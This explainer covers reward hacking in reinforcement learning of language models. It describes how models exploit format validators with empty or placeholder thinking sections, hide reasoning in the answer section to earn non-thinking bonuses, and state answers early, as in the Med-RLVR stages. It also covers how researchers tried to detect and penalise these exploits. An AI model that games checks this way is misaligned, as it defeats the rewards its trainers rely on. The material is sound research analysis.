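A small 2026 experiment tested the extreme case, in which only format is rewarded. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, with eight responses to each. The prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final answer in answer tags. A second run rewarded only correct answers, and a third weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3. The table shows results before and after training, with accuracy measured from the last number in each response.

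| Reward | Correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy, 0.3 format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With no answer reward, every group behaves like the all-wrong group, even if it contains right answers. The experimenter suggests that accuracy collapsed because the format signal vanished once all responses complied, leaving nothing to protect accuracy. That could explain why accuracy never recovered, but not why it had already dropped to 0.060 by step 20, while the model was still learning the format. The 512-token limit may have contributed, because a response cut off before it finishes never reaches the closing tag. Short responses are therefore safer under such a reward, as quick guesses were in FrameThinker. The prompt also contained an example with 42 inside the tags, and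 copying it would satisfy a check for tags alone.

The mixed reward improved both measures, which surprised the experimenter. The inequality above helps explain why. The bonus was worth about 0.43 times the accuracy reward (0.3/0.7). At the start, an average group had about 4.9 responses without the format and 3.0 that earned the accuracy reward. Multiplying 4.9 by 0.43 gives 2.1, which is less than 3.0, so a tagged wrong answer scored below average in a typical group. On harder problems, the same weights could have put such an answer above average.

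### A format bonus hidden in the extractor

The same experimenter compared three extractors on 500 responses. The lenient one could pick up the correct number from anywhere in the working, the second took the last number in the response, and the strict one read only the answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified each response's actual final answer and agreed with the experimenter's own labels on 48 of 50 responses. Precision below is the share of an extractor's accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers it accepted.

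| Extractor | Precision | Recall | Accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.46 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.32 |
| Strict tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from separate runs that used each extractor for the reward. The judge model graded one response to each of 50 test problems, generated by always choosing the most likely next token. The untrained model scored 0.46 on this test. Training with the extractor that measured answers best gave the lowest score, but the ranking is uncertain. A single problem changes a score by 0.02, and each run used only one random seed. The order also changed when the experimenter sampled responses instead, with the lenient extractor first and strict tags last.

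The strict extractor had a clearer effect. During training with it, the share of responses it marked correct rose from 0.100 to 0.270, mostly because the extractor could read more of the answers. The share with correct tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while accuracy among tagged responses rose only from about 24% to 30%. An answer reward of this kind contains a format reward even if the designer never added one, although a response earns it only when its answer is right.

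Other comparisons of explicit format credit are mixed. *Binary Beats Tiered*, a blog post about another 0.5B model on GSM8K, reports 35.9% accuracy with a right-or-wrong reward and 33.2% with one that gave credit for format and near misses. Three seeds of a later configuration differed by about four points, so the gap could be chance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that simple additive format rewards often gave the best results on maths, but that a stricter rule requiring fewer than 70 characters after the final boxed answer led to early collapse.

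### When format alone matched the answer reward

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, got the opposite result with a format-only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems without checking whether its answers were right. For about the first 15 steps, it improved as much as a model trained with GRPO and rewarded for correct answers. They estimate that this phase produced more than 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only model barely improved.

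Their format reward required a boxed final answer containing valid mathematics, so an empty box or a broken expression such as `x +* 2` failed. It did not involve think or answer tags. The two experiments also differed in other ways.

| | GSM8K experiment | Xin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Format before and after | 43.8% → 100% | 87.3% → 96.3% |
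| Accuracy before and after | 22.8% → 2.5% | 61.7% → 70.1% |
| Longest response in training | 512 tokens | 3,072 tokens |

The second column shows results on MATH-500, a harder set of problems than GSM8K. Training on correct answers brought the larger model to 74.0%, about four points higher than training on format alone.

The box check can't explain the difference by itself, since a wrong number is also valid mathematics. The model's existing ability probably matters more. Xin and colleagues found that the untrained model often spoiled its output with repetition or extra boxes, and that this stopped within 15 steps. Its format score rose by 9.0 points and its accuracy by 8.4, as you would expect if training mainly fixed how it presented answers it could already find. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 94.0% of MATH-500 both before and after format-only training. Xin and colleagues expect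 limited gains from a weaker base model. The 0.5B model had less existing ability for training to bring out and much more formatting to learn, and it could learn the formatting without preserving its arithmetic ability.

Gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B may also be misleading. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the test was in Qwen's original training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Other researchers point to Qwen's tendency to reason in code or its general strength, and the review leaves the question open.

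The choice of template can also inflate such gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that a mismatched template makes the untrained model look weaker than it is, so part of the later improvement only recovers ability the model already had. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small gain on a benchmark that the model had probably not seen. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the paper suggests that the model may only have adapted to the format. If so, format training can raise a score without improving the model's mathematics, and a format-only reward that appears to work on Qwen2.5-Math may do nothing for another model.

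## Empty and filler thinking sections

A format bonus trains a model to produce tags, and the shortest thinking section has nothing between them. A section with a single token such as "Okay" is barely longer. Filler takes up more space but adds no reasoning. It may be text that would suit any question, a copy of the question, or placeholder words from the prompt's template. A validator that checks only the tags gives all of these the same reward as a page of careful working.

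### A pattern that matches nothing

Programmers usually write "some text between the tags" as `.*?`, and the first thing this lazy pattern tries is the empty string. The format pattern in maxent-grpo uses this expression three times:

`(?si)‹think›.*?‹/think›.*?<answer>.*?</answer>`

It therefore matches a response with no content at all:

`‹think›‹/think›<answer></answer>`

This response earns only the format reward, because it contains no answer to grade. It could also earn the answer reward if it had a guess between the answer tags.

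The Fireworks AI pattern from the "5+4" example is slightly stricter because it requires a line break after the opening think tag, but a thinking section containing only a line break still satisfies it.

### TRL's think_format_reward

Hugging Face's training library has a ready-made validator called `think_format_reward`, which returns 1.0 or 0.0. TRL uses this pattern for it:

`^‹think›(?!.*‹think›)(.*?)‹/think›.*$`

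The response must start with an opening think tag. The negative lookahead rejects the response if another opening tag appears later. `(.*?)` matches the thinking section, and the closing tag must follow. The final `.*$` matches any remaining text, or none.

Hugging Face's unit tests for the function include this response:

```
‹think›‹/think›
This is my answer.
```

The opening tag matches, and the lookahead finds no second opening tag. The lazy group matches zero characters, the closing tag comes next, and the match succeeds. A comment beside the test labels the case "Empty reasoning", and the expected reward is 1.0.

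The other four valid examples contain a sentence of reasoning, in one case with an unrelated tag inside it. The nine invalid examples all have a fault in the tags:

| Fault | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| No closing tag | 2 |
| No tags | 2 |
| No opening tag | 2 |
| Text before the opening tag | 1 |
| One thinking section nested in another | 1 |
| A second thinking section | 1 |

No test rejects a response for the contents of its thinking section. The pattern doesn't require an answer either, so the two tags alone (15 characters) would earn the full format reward.

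### A flaw or a division of labour

The test shows that Hugging Face's developers considered the empty case and chose to accept it. One reason to accept it is that Hugging Face describes the function as a check that the reasoning is enclosed in think tags, and other functions in the library grade the answer. Another is that developers of a general-purpose library can't know how much thinking a task needs. Some models are supposed to leave the section empty on easy questions, and a stricter validator would penalise them for it.

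None of the three other reward functions that TRL documents checks the thinking section either. One compares the answer with the reference, another does the same using only the text after the last closing think tag, and the third penalises responses that exceed a length limit. A correct answer after an empty thinking section therefore earns 1 for format and 1 for accuracy, with no length penalty. Adding careful reasoning before the same answer can't raise that score, and may lower it if the response becomes too long.

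Accepting an empty section is reasonable for this function, but it leaves a loophole in any reward that relies on the function to make a model reason.

The validator in Verifiers' *ThinkParser* requires exactly one opening tag, exactly one closing tag, and some text after the closing tag, so an empty thinking section passes. This makes sense if the check is meant to protect the extractor, which needs an answer to return but never reads the thinking section. The example reward in the documentation weights this format check at 0.1 and correctness at 1.

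### Runs in which the thinking disappeared

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) give a clear example of filler in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*. They trained small models to read a maths question with five candidate solutions and give a final answer. They prompted the models to think carefully and evaluate the candidates. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.05, and anything else earned 0.

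Responses quickly became shorter at all three model sizes, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The thinking section often contained only the phrase "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions. The same phrase appears in the R1 template and in the system prompt in Swift's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for another training library. A model trained with such a prompt can copy the phrase as filler.

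Qi and colleagues suggest that detailed reasoning was less useful here because the model already had several candidate solutions. Their results support this, since a version trained to answer without thinking did only slightly worse. The 3B model answered 93.3% of GSM8K questions correctly, and in most of those cases it copied an answer from a candidate. It still outperformed a majority vote among the candidates on the harder MATH problems, scoring 76.8% compared with 68.2%. Whether this counts as gaming depends on why the designer wanted the thinking section. The model was accurate, but its thinking section contained only the placeholder, so readers couldn't use it to learn why the model chose an answer.

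The training formula may also have favoured short responses. It divides each response's contribution by its length, so if a 10-token and a 200-token response are both correct and have the same advantage, each token of the short one gets 20 times the weight. When most answers are right, this pushes the model towards shorter responses.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar decline on a task with true-or-false answers, where the reward depended on whether the final label was right. Explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became "semantically empty". The researchers call this reward hacking, and they changed how the update handles length to reduce bias in the update. A true-or-false task encourages shortcuts because a random guess is right half the time when the labels are balanced.

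The prompt can also make thinking unnecessary. In one comparison from *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model received a complete hint with each training question. It earned high rewards almost at once with answers of only a few tokens, because it could take the result from the hint.

Some designers penalise length to save computing time. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) warns that under GRPO such penalties often make both response length and accuracy fall suddenly. One possible reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, the weight of a length penalty cancels, just as the weight of a format bonus does, and the shortest response gets the highest advantage.

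However, a rising share of empty thinking sections isn't always a fault. In two projects, the designers wanted the empty sections, so the models weren't exploiting a loophole. *AdaptR1* (2026) trains models to skip unneeded thinking during multi-step searches. On one set of questions, the share of skipped thinking rose from 13% to 51% while the answers improved. *Think or Not?* (2025) first shows a vision-language model examples with the thoughts removed, then uses reinforcement learning to teach it when to skip thinking. The model skipped more often as its reward rose, but when it did think, its responses stayed about as long as those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO.

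### Requiring one character

The simplest repair is to replace `.*?` with `.+?`, since a plus sign requires at least one character. A space or a line break is enough to satisfy it. The new pattern can even accept an empty section, as in this response:

`‹think›‹/think›‹/think›`

The match must include at least one character before the closing tag, so it can't end at the first one. It continues to the second closing tag and treats the first as the content of the thinking section.

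A more reliable check extracts the text before the first closing tag, removes spaces and line breaks, and tests whether anything remains. This rejects both tricks but accepts "Okay", a full stop or the copied placeholder.

### Requiring a minimum length

Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025), in *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried imposing a minimum length after their model had stopped thinking. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model to translate literary English into Chinese. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained it on 4,000 translations with long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1.

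A second model scored each translation from 0 to 100, and any response in the wrong format scored 0. With only these rewards, the model being trained soon stopped reasoning before translating, and this lasted for the rest of training. It presumably kept the thinking tags to avoid a score of 0 but left little or nothing between them.

Wang and colleagues then gave a score of 0 to any response with fewer than ten tokens of thinking. The trained model wrote a few general sentences instead, such as "first I have to understand the meaning of the sentence", followed by a promise to write fluent Chinese. The text could have introduced any translation. Their example has 32 words, so a minimum of 30 tokens wouldn't have caught it either.

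A ten-token minimum would catch "reasoning process here" but not a copy of a long enough question, which the Logic-RL model also produced. A copied question would even pass a relevance test that compares the thinking with the question.

Wang and colleagues' final design has the judge grade the thinking as well. The judge gives 0 points for no real analysis, 20 for a slight analysis and 40 for a detailed one. The thinking still shrank from more than 800 tokens to about 100 in the first 100 steps, but then slowly grew to about 200. The models trained without this grade produced clearly worse translations on every measure and sometimes mixed languages.

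The comparison suggests that thinking helped with this task, even though the translation reward alone didn't preserve it. The researchers think the model needed time to find deeper reasoning that improved its translations. Once a model stops writing its reasoning, training has no examples of such reasoning to reinforce.

A judge can reject generic filler, but its prompt covers whether the thinking contains a detailed analysis, not whether the translation follows from it. A model could write a good analysis and then ignore it, although Wang and colleagues don't report this happening.

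The judge's preferences also affected the translations. By step 300, the model had adopted a classical Chinese style that the judge seemed to favour. It later dropped the style when translations were graded out of 100, but in a run with a three-point scale, the style grew stronger and lasted until the end of training. The grade for thinking also has only three levels, so small improvements may earn nothing. Running the judge took eight of the project's sixteen GPUs.

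### Penalising emptiness

A designer can also subtract points for an empty thinking section. Kazakov and Javat (2026) did this in *Structure Over Scale*, a study of ways to update only part of a model's parameters. They trained base models without worked examples, so the models had to learn both the layout and the mathematics from the reward.

A correct answer earns 1. The format score adds or subtracts the following:

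| Feature of the response | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid closing think tag | +0.375 |
| Some text after the thinking section | +0.375 |
| Empty thinking section | −0.6 |
| Missing or unclosed tags | −0.3 |
| Too much repetition | −0.5 |
| Invented user turns | −0.75 |

A response with an empty thinking section and an answer gets both bonuses and the penalty for emptiness:

$$0.375 + 0.375 - 0.6 = +0.15$$

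It still earns a positive format reward, but being positive matters less than how the score compares with others in the group. The next table gives the totals for wrong and right answers, assuming that a response without a closing tag gets neither bonus and loses only the 0.3 for malformed tags.

| Response | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, then an answer | 0.75 | 1.75 |
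| One word of thinking, then an answer | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Empty thinking, then an answer | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| No closing tag | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose a group has eight wrong answers, four with no closing tag and four with an empty thinking section. The average reward is −0.075. Kazakov and Javat don't divide by the standard deviation, so the empty responses get an advantage of +0.225 and become more likely. Once the model closes its tags, the penalty starts to discourage empty sections. If four wrong answers have empty sections and four have one word of thinking, the average reward is 0.45. The empty responses then get an advantage of −0.3 and the one-word responses get +0.3, so training favours the one-word responses.

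The penalty is therefore large enough to discourage empty thinking sections. Thinking would have to lower accuracy by more than 60 percentage points before an empty section scored higher. However, a single word in the section avoids the penalty completely. Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 1.1 would make an empty section score lower than a response with no closing tag, but a one-word section would still score 0.75.

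Kazakov and Javat argue that the reward prevents hacking because the maximum format bonus, 0.75, is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. This limit doesn't help when every answer in a group is wrong. Their main training set contains only very hard problems, and with one common training method, Llama 3.1 8B reached 2.7% accuracy. If all the problems were equally hard, about 80% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer at that rate.

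The limit also does not account for the penalties. Under the table's assumption, a right answer without a closing tag scores 0.7, slightly less than a wrong answer in perfect format.

Kazakov and Javat use a penalty to guard against empty thinking sections, but they report no run in which the sections became empty. *SAIL-RL* also guards against this exploit without reporting that it occurred. If its model chooses to think but writes something empty or irrelevant, the thinking score is 0, which leaves only the format reward, a tenth of the total. How well this works against filler depends on how reliably the grader recognises it.

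### Reasoning hidden in the answer section

Hybrid models have the opposite incentive, because they receive more reward for a correct answer when the thinking section is empty. They can still receive this extra reward if they reason in the answer section instead.

In the setup that *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* describes, the prompt ends with an opening think tag, and the code classifies any response that begins with the closing tag as non-thinking, whatever follows. In one example, a model closes the section at once and then reasons at length about a morning walk problem, with remarks such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It writes a second closing tag before giving the correct answer, 204. Verifiers' rule of exactly one closing tag would reject this response. TRL's pattern, which counts only opening tags, would accept it once the tag from the prompt was restored.

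The paper tests a simple reward for hybrid models, taken from an earlier method called AutoThink. A correct answer earns 1 with thinking and 2 without. A wrong answer earns 0 with thinking and −1 without. If a model is right with probability q when it reasons, its average reward is q for reasoning openly. If it hides the same reasoning in the answer section, the average becomes

$$2q - (1 - q) = 3q - 1$$

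Hiding the reasoning pays better whenever q is above one half. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it reasons and 60% of the time when it answers directly. The average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reason in the thinking section | 0.8 |
| Answer directly | 0.8 |
| Leave the thinking section empty and reason in the answer section | 1.4 |

AutoThink's published models show the effect. After the first stage of training, its supposedly non-thinking responses to 2024 AIME problems averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as its thinking responses, which averaged 11,976.

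AdaptThink, a later method, applies the same length limit to non-thinking responses for every question. An honest solution to a hard problem can be longer than all the reasoning a model needs for an easy one, so a limit low enough to prevent hidden reasoning on easy problems also penalizes honest solutions to hard ones.

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* instead sets each question's limit at twice the average length of the answer sections in the responses that used thinking. A non-thinking response over this limit scores −2, even if its answer is right. If no response in the group used thinking, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

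In one of the paper's examples, a short problem about a continued fraction, the original model used 1,342 tokens to think and 479 to present its solution. A limit based on that response alone would be 958 tokens. The trained model's direct answer took 579 tokens and would pass, but the original reasoning would exceed the limit if it were moved into the answer section.

The paper compares the average length of non-thinking responses from several methods, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

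| Method | Control on hidden reasoning | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, first stage | None | 5,876 |
| AdaptThink, default setting | One limit for all questions | 2,281 |
| *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* | A limit for each question | 837 |
| Thinkless | About 2 million training examples | 402 |

Thinkless has the shortest responses, but its average covers only three of the five benchmarks because it never skipped thinking on the two AIME tests. Its initial training also needs about 50 times as many examples as the other methods use for reinforcement learning. The methods differ in other ways too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the limit.

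An experiment that removed the limit gives more direct evidence. The researchers counted a non-thinking response as hacked if it contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". These are the average rates on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Training step | Simple reward | Reward with a limit for each question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

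With the limit, the final model's rate stayed below 10% on all five benchmarks. The model averaged 41.0% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for the original model, and used fewer than half as many tokens. It skipped thinking on about 29% of responses to one of the easier benchmarks and on less than 2% of responses to the AIME tests.

Counting words such as "wait" is an imperfect way to find hidden reasoning, because an honest answer can contain them and a model can reason without them. The measure is more trustworthy here because the reward limits length and doesn't penalise the words. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that shrinks as a correct response uses more words such as "wait" and "hmm", except when the model is in thinking mode on maths and reasoning tasks. A model trained this way could learn to avoid the words but keep reasoning, so their absence would no longer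 be good evidence that there is no hidden reasoning.

The separate limits also allow some hidden reasoning. A non-thinking response can be up to twice as long as a normal solution, which may be enough for a short calculation. When every response in a group skips thinking, the limit is 1,000 tokens, however easy the question is.

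## Answers given away inside the thinking section

A response can have every tag in place and still show no reasoning if its thinking section only states the answer. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti give an example from a question about a man with itchy, watery eyes. The thinking section is a single sentence naming ketotifen eye drops as the best treatment, and the answer section contains only the letter B.

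This response would pass both a check for an empty thinking section and a ten-token minimum. A model can make the section longer by adding an explanation after the answer. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation can't have helped it reach that answer, though it could still lead the model to give a different one in the answer section.

### The Med-RLVR run

The fullest account of this behaviour is *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research. The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method before GRPO, to train Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter base model, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The training data included the correct letters but no worked reasoning.

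The reward is gated, with a penalty for failing the format check:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | −1 |
| Valid format, wrong letter | 0 |
| Valid format, right letter | 1 |

Apart from the format check, the reward does not depend on the text in the thinking section. A random guess on a question with six options earns 0.17 on average if the tags are right, and a response with excellent reasoning but no tags loses a point.

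The training worked by the usual measure, accuracy. On the exam's test questions, the model scored about the same as one that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to give only the answer letter. On 818 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, it scored about eight percentage points higher.

### Six stages

Zhang and colleagues divide the run into six stages:

| Stage | Their name | What the model wrote |
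|---|---|---|
| 1 | Format failure | Brief responses without the required layout |
| 2 | Verbose formatter | The right layout, with wordy reasoning |
| 3 | Concise structurer | The right layout, with shorter reasoning |
| 4 | Direct answer hacker | The answer at once, in a much shorter thinking section |
| 5 | Step-by-step exploit | Long reasoning before the opening think tag |
| 6 | Reintegrated reasoning | Concise reasoning inside the thinking section again, with some gaming left |

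Zhang and colleagues illustrate each stage with one response and don't report how common each behaviour was. The first-stage example, about a patient with high blood sugar, already contains a sensible argument. They conclude that the base model could reason from the start and only had to learn the layout.

In the fourth stage, the model might open its thinking section with "The correct answer is C" and then explain why. As with Logic-RL's reward, longer reasoning increases the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer more likely. Their PPO formula also divides by response length, which favours short correct responses, as it did in Qi and colleagues' runs.

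The boundary between the third and fourth stages isn't sharp. In the third-stage example, a man with chest pain needs another drug besides aspirin. The response's second sentence already recommends clopidogrel, and the rest rejects each of the other four drugs as "not the best choice for this patient" without giving a reason. The sixth-stage response to the same question has only two sentences of thinking, so a rule based on length would score it lower. But its argument is stronger because it gives the reason before the answer: the patient's condition calls for an antiplatelet drug, and clopidogrel is one.

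The fifth stage moved the reasoning out of the thinking section. In the example, about a woman with abdominal pain and nausea, the model first announces that it will go through the options step by step. It does so with no tags at all, and its concluding sentence then runs straight into them:

`... symptoms is ‹think› Obstruction of the cystic duct ‹/think› <answer> E </answer>`

Software that reads only the thinking section would find just the five-word answer and miss the reasoning, which a person would find by reading the whole response.

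### What the validator must have allowed

Zhang and colleagues don't print their validator, but the fifth-stage example shows that it almost certainly accepted text before the opening think tag and required no more than a few words inside. An invalid format earns −1, less than a wrong answer in a valid format, so training should have made a rejected layout rarer. Instead, this layout became common enough to define a stage. The validator may have used Python's `search` with a pattern that had no caret, or it may have checked only that the tags were present and in order.

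Other validators would have scored the response differently. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, uses `fullmatch` with a pattern that begins with the think tag, so a response with any text before the tag fails. The format reward in *SATQuest* (2025), which trains models on logic problems, accepts the tagged part anywhere in the response and scores the response in proportion to that part's share of it. If three quarters of the characters came before the think tag, the format score would drop to 0.25.

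The prompt also allowed this exploit because it didn't end with an opening think tag. Zhang and colleagues left the tag out because the model learned the layout quickly without it. With the tag, the model's first words would have been inside the thinking section, but the model could still have closed the section immediately and reasoned afterwards, as the hybrid models did.

Longer reasoning in the fifth stage suggests that written steps still helped the model earn answer reward. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, where they trained Qwen3 models with a prompt that already contained an empty, closed thinking section. On AIME problems, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while its average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and its use of words such as "wait" rose tenfold. This wasn't gaming, since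 nobody had asked the model to put its reasoning elsewhere, but it shows that an answer reward can encourage reasoning wherever the model has room for it.

The old layout can also reappear. When Zhu and colleagues tripled the size of the weight changes from training, 51% of responses contained a closing think tag, usually near the end, although the model had never opened a thinking section. A validator that counts tags would reject those responses.

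### Two penalties that failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward that took points off for wrong answers. Accuracy fell slightly, and the model gave the answer away in its thinking section more often.

That increase is puzzling. Suppose the model is right with probability p when it reasons first and q when it answers at once. Under the original reward, reasoning first earns p − q more on average. If a wrong answer costs c points, the difference becomes

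$$(1 + c)(p - q)$$

If the model is 50% accurate with reasoning and 45% accurate without it, a one-point penalty for wrong answers doubles the gain from reasoning, from 0.05 to 0.10. The penalty should have encouraged reasoning if reasoning made the model more accurate. Perhaps reasoning added little accuracy on these questions, although the return of long reasoning in the fifth stage suggests otherwise. The increase could also reflect chance differences between runs. A one-point penalty would also have meant that a wrong answer in the right format scored no better than a broken format. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of their penalty or explain the result.

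Zhang and colleagues then penalised early answers directly, and the model found other ways to word them. They don't describe the detector, but a rule against "The correct answer is" would miss the sentence about ketotifen, and adding that sentence to the rule would still leave many other wordings. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, showed similar patterns. The researchers suspect that a more capable base model, or one first trained on worked examples, might behave better, but they leave this for later work.

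Penalties on wording don't always fail in this way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, the average maths response contained 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21. These figures imply that responses were about 9,700 characters long without the penalty and 2,900 with it, so the model didn't simply replace the penalised words with others. However, the run without the penalty may also have lacked other controls on length.

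### Do few options make the shortcut pay?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early answers arise because a multiple-choice question lists the candidates in the prompt. With only a few to choose from, the model can often be right without working anything out. Samples that answer at once would then often be rewarded, and training would make them more common. They say that nobody had observed this behaviour in maths or coding, where there are far more possible answers.

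Results on other tasks fit this account. Logic-RL's three-person puzzles have eight possible answers, and its model also learned to skip the reasoning. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a model that classifies memes wrote steadily shorter responses on one dataset until the reward included a term for the length of its thinking. This evidence is indirect, because a short response doesn't necessarily give the answer early.

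Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, varied the options while keeping the questions the same. They first split the chance that a model picks the right option after flawed reasoning into two parts:

$$(1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight on blind guessing, and s is the chance that the model picks the right option for some other bad reason, such as the alternatives looking silly. Adding options reduces only the guessing term, while making the wrong options more plausible reduces s.

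They trained two models on questions from MMLU-Pro and tested them on questions with ten options:

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Qwen2-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest wrong one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random wrong one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, most tempting wrong one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

A blind guess has a 50% chance of being right in all the two-option rows, yet training with the weakest wrong option led to lower accuracy and shorter responses. Responses stayed longer with a tempting wrong option, as they did with ten options. The extra accuracy from training with ten options is harder to interpret because the test also had ten, and Guo and colleagues found that models do best when training and test questions have the same number of options.

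A language model looked through a sample of responses for ones that earned the reward despite flawed reasoning, and people checked its judgments. Increasing the number of answer options from two to ten cut the rate of such responses from 24.1% to 9.5%, and replacing weak wrong options with tempting ones cut it from 26% to 11%.

The number of options therefore matters, as Zhang and colleagues supposed, but a short list alone doesn't remove the benefit of thinking. The shortcut works when the model can spot the right option without thinking, and obviously wrong alternatives make that easy even on a longer list. Guo and colleagues measured response length rather than early answers, and they trained chat models, whereas Med-RLVR used a base model.

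Some developers remove the answer options. *FEVO* (2025), which presents a set of models for finance, rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones to stop guessing. When Guo and colleagues removed the options from their medical training questions, average accuracy over five benchmarks hardly changed for Qwen2-7B (40.8% against 40.9%) and rose by one point for Llama. Keeping the options but making the wrong ones more tempting raised average accuracy by 1.7 and 2.5 points, respectively.

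Open-ended questions also allow other exploits. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every case or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases.

### An embedding penalty and a word limit

Tarek and Beheshti designed a reward against both of the Med-RLVR exploits. It combines three parts:

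$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

The first part, R_binary, is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula does not define a value for a right answer in the wrong format, which reasoning before the think tag can produce.

P_answer penalizes answers given early, inside the thinking section. The code embeds the whole section with a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then compares the result with embeddings of stored phrases such as "the correct answer is" and "Option C is the right one". If the highest cosine similarity (at most 1) exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty; otherwise the penalty is zero.

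P_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the opening think tag. With a 45-word limit, one of those tested, a model could still write a brief diagnosis before the tag without penalty.

If a right answer follows a thinking section with a similarity of 0.8, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If wrong answers in the same format also lose 0.4, answering early would have to raise accuracy by more than 40 percentage points to increase the average reward. This strongly discourages early answers when the detector works, but a reworded answer that stays below the threshold is not penalized. The ketotifen example contains none of the stored phrases that the paper quotes, so detecting it would depend on the embedding. Adding a long explanation after an early answer could also lower the similarity, because the code compares the whole section, regardless of where the answer appears.

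### How strong the results are

Tarek and Beheshti trained 3B chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on 1,000 medical questions with four options each. They tested them on 200 similar questions and 200 less familiar ones from MMLU-Pro's health subset. The table shows their "hacking rate", the rate at which responses broke either rule:

| Model and test | Before training | Trained without the new reward | Trained with it |
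|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar questions | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, unfamiliar questions | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama, familiar questions | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama, unfamiliar questions | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Qwen improved on both tests, and its accuracy on familiar questions rose from 34% to 40%. Llama's accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 20% to 15% while its hacking rate rose. Tarek and Beheshti attribute Llama's results to the broader knowledge these questions require, but it isn't clear why a lack of knowledge would make a model break the format.

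With 200 questions, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about three to five percentage points. Qwen's drops of 18 and 25 points are too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Llama's changes of five and four points could be due to chance. This calculation doesn't include variation between training runs, which might be larger.

The paper gives Qwen's rates on familiar questions as 0.23 ± 0.42 and 0.05 ± 0.2, but doesn't define these very wide ranges. They are close to the standard deviation of individual yes-or-no results at those rates. If that is what they are, they don't measure the uncertainty of the average. If they instead describe variation between runs, the two results overlap almost completely.

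The measure is a bigger problem. It uses the same two detectors as the penalties, so a model that learned to word its early answers differently would appear to have stopped giving them. It also counts violations that training didn't cause. Qwen had a rate of 0.60 before it earned any reward, which suggests it often ignored the layout rather than gamed it.

Almost all the measured violations were excess text before the think tag. In a comparison of thresholds, 13% of responses from the model trained without the new reward had too much text there, and at most 1% gave the answer away inside the thinking section. With the new reward, the figures were 2% and 0%. The word limit may well have worked, but there were almost no early answers for the embedding penalty to reduce, so its effect on them remains untested. Some of the similarity thresholds tested were above 1, where the penalty could never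 apply.

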